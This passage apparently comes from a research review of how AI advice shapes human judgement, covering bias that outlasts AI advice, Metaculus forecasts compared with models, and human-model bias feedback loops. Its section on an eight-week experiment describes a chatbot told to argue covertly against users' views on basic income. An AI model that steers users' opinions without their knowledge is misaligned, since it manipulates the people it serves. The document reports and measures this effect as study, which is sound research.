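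Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the remaining errors. People may have learnt the AI's mistake, or they may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again. Images with equal numbers of dark and light cells help to distinguish between these explanations, because carelessness alone would not favour either answer. In the 2023 experiments, people who had used the AI were more likely to classify such images in the direction of its error, so at least some of them had probably learnt the bias.

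The evidence that the warning helps is mixed. The warning clearly reduced errors in the experiment with 198 people. In the experiment with 243, errors did not differ reliably between people who were warned and people who were not, whether the AI was on or off. But after the AI was switched off, only the unwarned people made reliably more errors than those who had never used it.

The 2026 experiments support the original finding, but they are not an independent replication, because the same two researchers ran them using the same task. Participants did the whole task in one sitting, which took about 13 minutes in the largest 2026 experiment, so the results show only that the error lasts for a few minutes after the advice ends.

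### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Outside the laboratory, people have other sources of information and can ignore a model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs that AI had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. It compared the site's combined human forecasts with those of three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known.

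The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which overstates how alike the models are. Spiro takes it as evidence that they work almost like a single forecaster, but measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors just because they faced the same outcomes.

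Spiro then checked whether human errors had become more like the models' errors since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The table gives the average error in five categories. A positive number means the forecasts were too high.

| Category | Questions before and after | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 and 11 | +0.079 | +0.001 | +0.017 |
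| Geopolitics | 90 and 19 | +0.074 | +0.068 | −0.065 |
| Health | 34 and 6 | +0.121 | −0.016 | +0.168 |
| Society | 31 and 15 | +0.167 | +0.133 | +0.027 |
| Technology | 16 and 8 | +0.249 | +0.250 | −0.081 |

Before ChatGPT, the human pattern closely matched the models', with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. If forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, the correlation should have risen. Spiro concludes that the models probably inherited human biases from their training text, and suggests that forecasters may since have learnt to correct for those biases. The questions may also have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

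The change in correlation may well be due to chance, because each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers and the change was far from statistically significant (p = 0.92). The change of sign also depends on eight technology questions. Without them, the correlations would be 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after it. The earlier match is also weak evidence that models copied people's biases. If events surprised everyone in the same direction, people and models would make similar errors even if neither had learnt from the other.

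A separate test compared human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that people moved 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points that separated them. The estimate was not reliably different from zero, and the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Forecasters made the later predictions in early 2023, before any of the three models existed, so they could have absorbed these biases only from earlier systems that shared them.

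Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI. Their combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who know less than the model they consult.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A larger experiment tested whether a chatbot could gradually change people's opinions during ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks. They instructed one version to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other versions were the same chatbot without that instruction.

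The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was about 1 percentage point, not reliably different from zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew. By contrast, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the experiment moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade people. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the covert version had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent still never saw a mention.

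Low exposure explains only part of the difference. If the covert arguments affected only the 60 percent who saw them, the average effect on those people was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The open conversation was also entirely about the subject, which the covert version mentioned only in passing. In addition, the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest.

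AI can be very persuasive when people do discuss a subject with it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, mainly because it could supply more information quickly. The covert chatbot's small effect therefore probably reflects how rarely and briefly it raised the subject.

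### When a loop amplifies a bias

Whether a bias grows on a full pass through the loop depends on how much the model exaggerates people's bias and how much of the model's bias people then adopt:

growth per pass = (model's bias / people's original bias) × share of the model's bias that people adopt

In the experiment with faces, the network turned a bias of 3.1 points into one of 15.3, about five times as large. By the last block, the new participants had a bias of 11.4 points, or 75 percent of the network's, so the bias grew to about 3.7 times its original size in one pass.

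In the experiment with dots, people adopted only about 8 percent of the algorithm's bias. At that rate, a model would have to exaggerate people's bias by a factor of more than 12 for the loop to amplify it. Both figures are rough because the share that people adopt rises with practice and a network's exaggeration depends on how noisy its labels are. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing.

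Differences between the tasks could explain why people adopted much more of the bias in some of them. The faces were hard to judge in half a second, and people saw the network's answer 300 times. Users of the covert chatbot saw its argument only two or three times on average, and could draw on other things they had heard about the economy. The forecasters had a record of doing better than the models. But even when Vicente and Matute's participants could see the correct answer, they often followed the AI.

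Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite hiring experiments in which people closely followed the racial preferences of a moderately biased model and resisted only when the bias was extreme. A feedback loop between people and models may therefore amplify a slight bias until people notice it and resist.

A bias could also weaken with time before the next model learns from it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The conversations moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60 percent of that effect remained three weeks later.
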